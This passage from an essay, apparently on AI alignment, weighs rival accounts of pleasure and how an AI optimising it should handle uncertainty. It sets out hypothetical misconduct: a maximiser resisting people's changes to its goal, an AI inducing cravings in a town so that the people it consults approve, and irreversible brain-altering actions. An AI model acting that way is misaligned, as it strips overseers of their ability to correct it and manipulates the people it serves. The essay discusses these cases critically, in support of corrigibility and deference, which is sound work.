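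Ren and colleagues came closer to testing motivation by giving models a way to end a conversation. Models were more likely to end the kinds of conversation they had said made them less happy, though this was much clearer in some models than in others. Williams suggests that a model might end those conversations only because it has learned which topics are inappropriate. Gilg and colleagues changed which task a model chose by altering one direction in its internal activity. That is better evidence of a value signal that drives choice, but such a signal may be closer to wanting than to liking.

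### What a mistake would cost

An AI that had to choose one of the four answers could compare what would happen if each were wrong. Here is what it would produce under each answer with a budget of 100, once a unit of wanting uses half as much of the budget as before. Under the two counting rules, a component is present in an episode if the episode has at least one unit of it.

| What "pleasure" refers to | Liking | Wanting | Evaluation |
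|---|---|---|---|
| liking alone | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| any of the components | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| all of the components together | 15.4 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| a weighted sum (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| a product of the three | 16.7 | 66.7 | 8.3 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only liking is good, the AI that picked liking does best, and the two AIs that require every component do about a third as well. If only evaluation is good, the AI that picked liking achieves nothing. An AI that requires every component achieves something whichever component turns out to be good.

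The insurance works less well if craving without satisfaction is bad, as it usually seems to be for the person who has it. In that case, the AIs that produce 200 units of wanting and no liking are worse than one that does nothing. Even with the product, people get four times as much wanting as liking. None of the rows guarantees any felt pleasantness, because the AI might produce liking that nobody feels. The zeros in the last row look harmless only because the table leaves out suffering, and an AI that concluded that "suffering" refers to nothing would let a surgeon operate without an anaesthetic.

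### Deferring to people

The AI could ask people what to do when its understanding of pleasure changes, and avoid anything it can't undo until they have decided. A hedonist who is unsure which component of valence is good has a reason to wait for more research, and an AI working for her has the same reason. The AI has a further reason to wait, because it has more power to do something permanent, such as altering people's brains.

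A maximiser wouldn't automatically accept changes to its goal. If its goal is to increase liking, it has a reason to stop people from changing the goal to felt pleasantness, because it would then produce less liking. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates, so that the agent no longer has a reason to protect its present goal as a means of achieving it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a robot with a fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves the person worse off, but she can benefit if she revises the goal at regular intervals after looking at the state of the world.

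But she has to be able to see what has gone wrong, and nobody can see how another person feels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can't make a training objective depend directly on something hidden from them. They can train an AI on people's words, facial expressions and choices, but not on felt pleasantness itself. Even people's ratings may not measure liking alone, as the music experiment suggested. So people who correct an AI may replace one imperfect sign of pleasure with another.

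The AI could also change the people it defers to. If it made everyone in a town crave something and then asked whether they wanted more, they would say yes. It would do better to consult people before it affects them, or to consult others it hasn't affected.

People may also reject a good answer because it is unfamiliar. Yudkowsky considers having one person review the results of different methods for working out what humanity values, and choose between them by whether they horrify him. He objects that ancient Greeks might have recoiled from a future that cared so little for glorious death in battle. A hedonist from 1900 might similarly have rejected the idea that craving isn't pleasure. This is a good reason not to let one person decide permanently, but an AI that decided alone would also be relying on the view of pleasure its programmers happened to write down.

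Waiting is harmful because people and animals are suffering now, but the AI needn't wait for everything. Relieving a toothache reduces dislike, the urge to escape and felt unpleasantness all at once, so nearly every account of suffering supports it, and a dentist can do it without ruling out any later choice. An implant that made someone want things more strongly for the rest of his life would be good on some accounts of pleasure and terrible on others. The AI could help the dentist today and leave the implant until people know more about what they would be getting.
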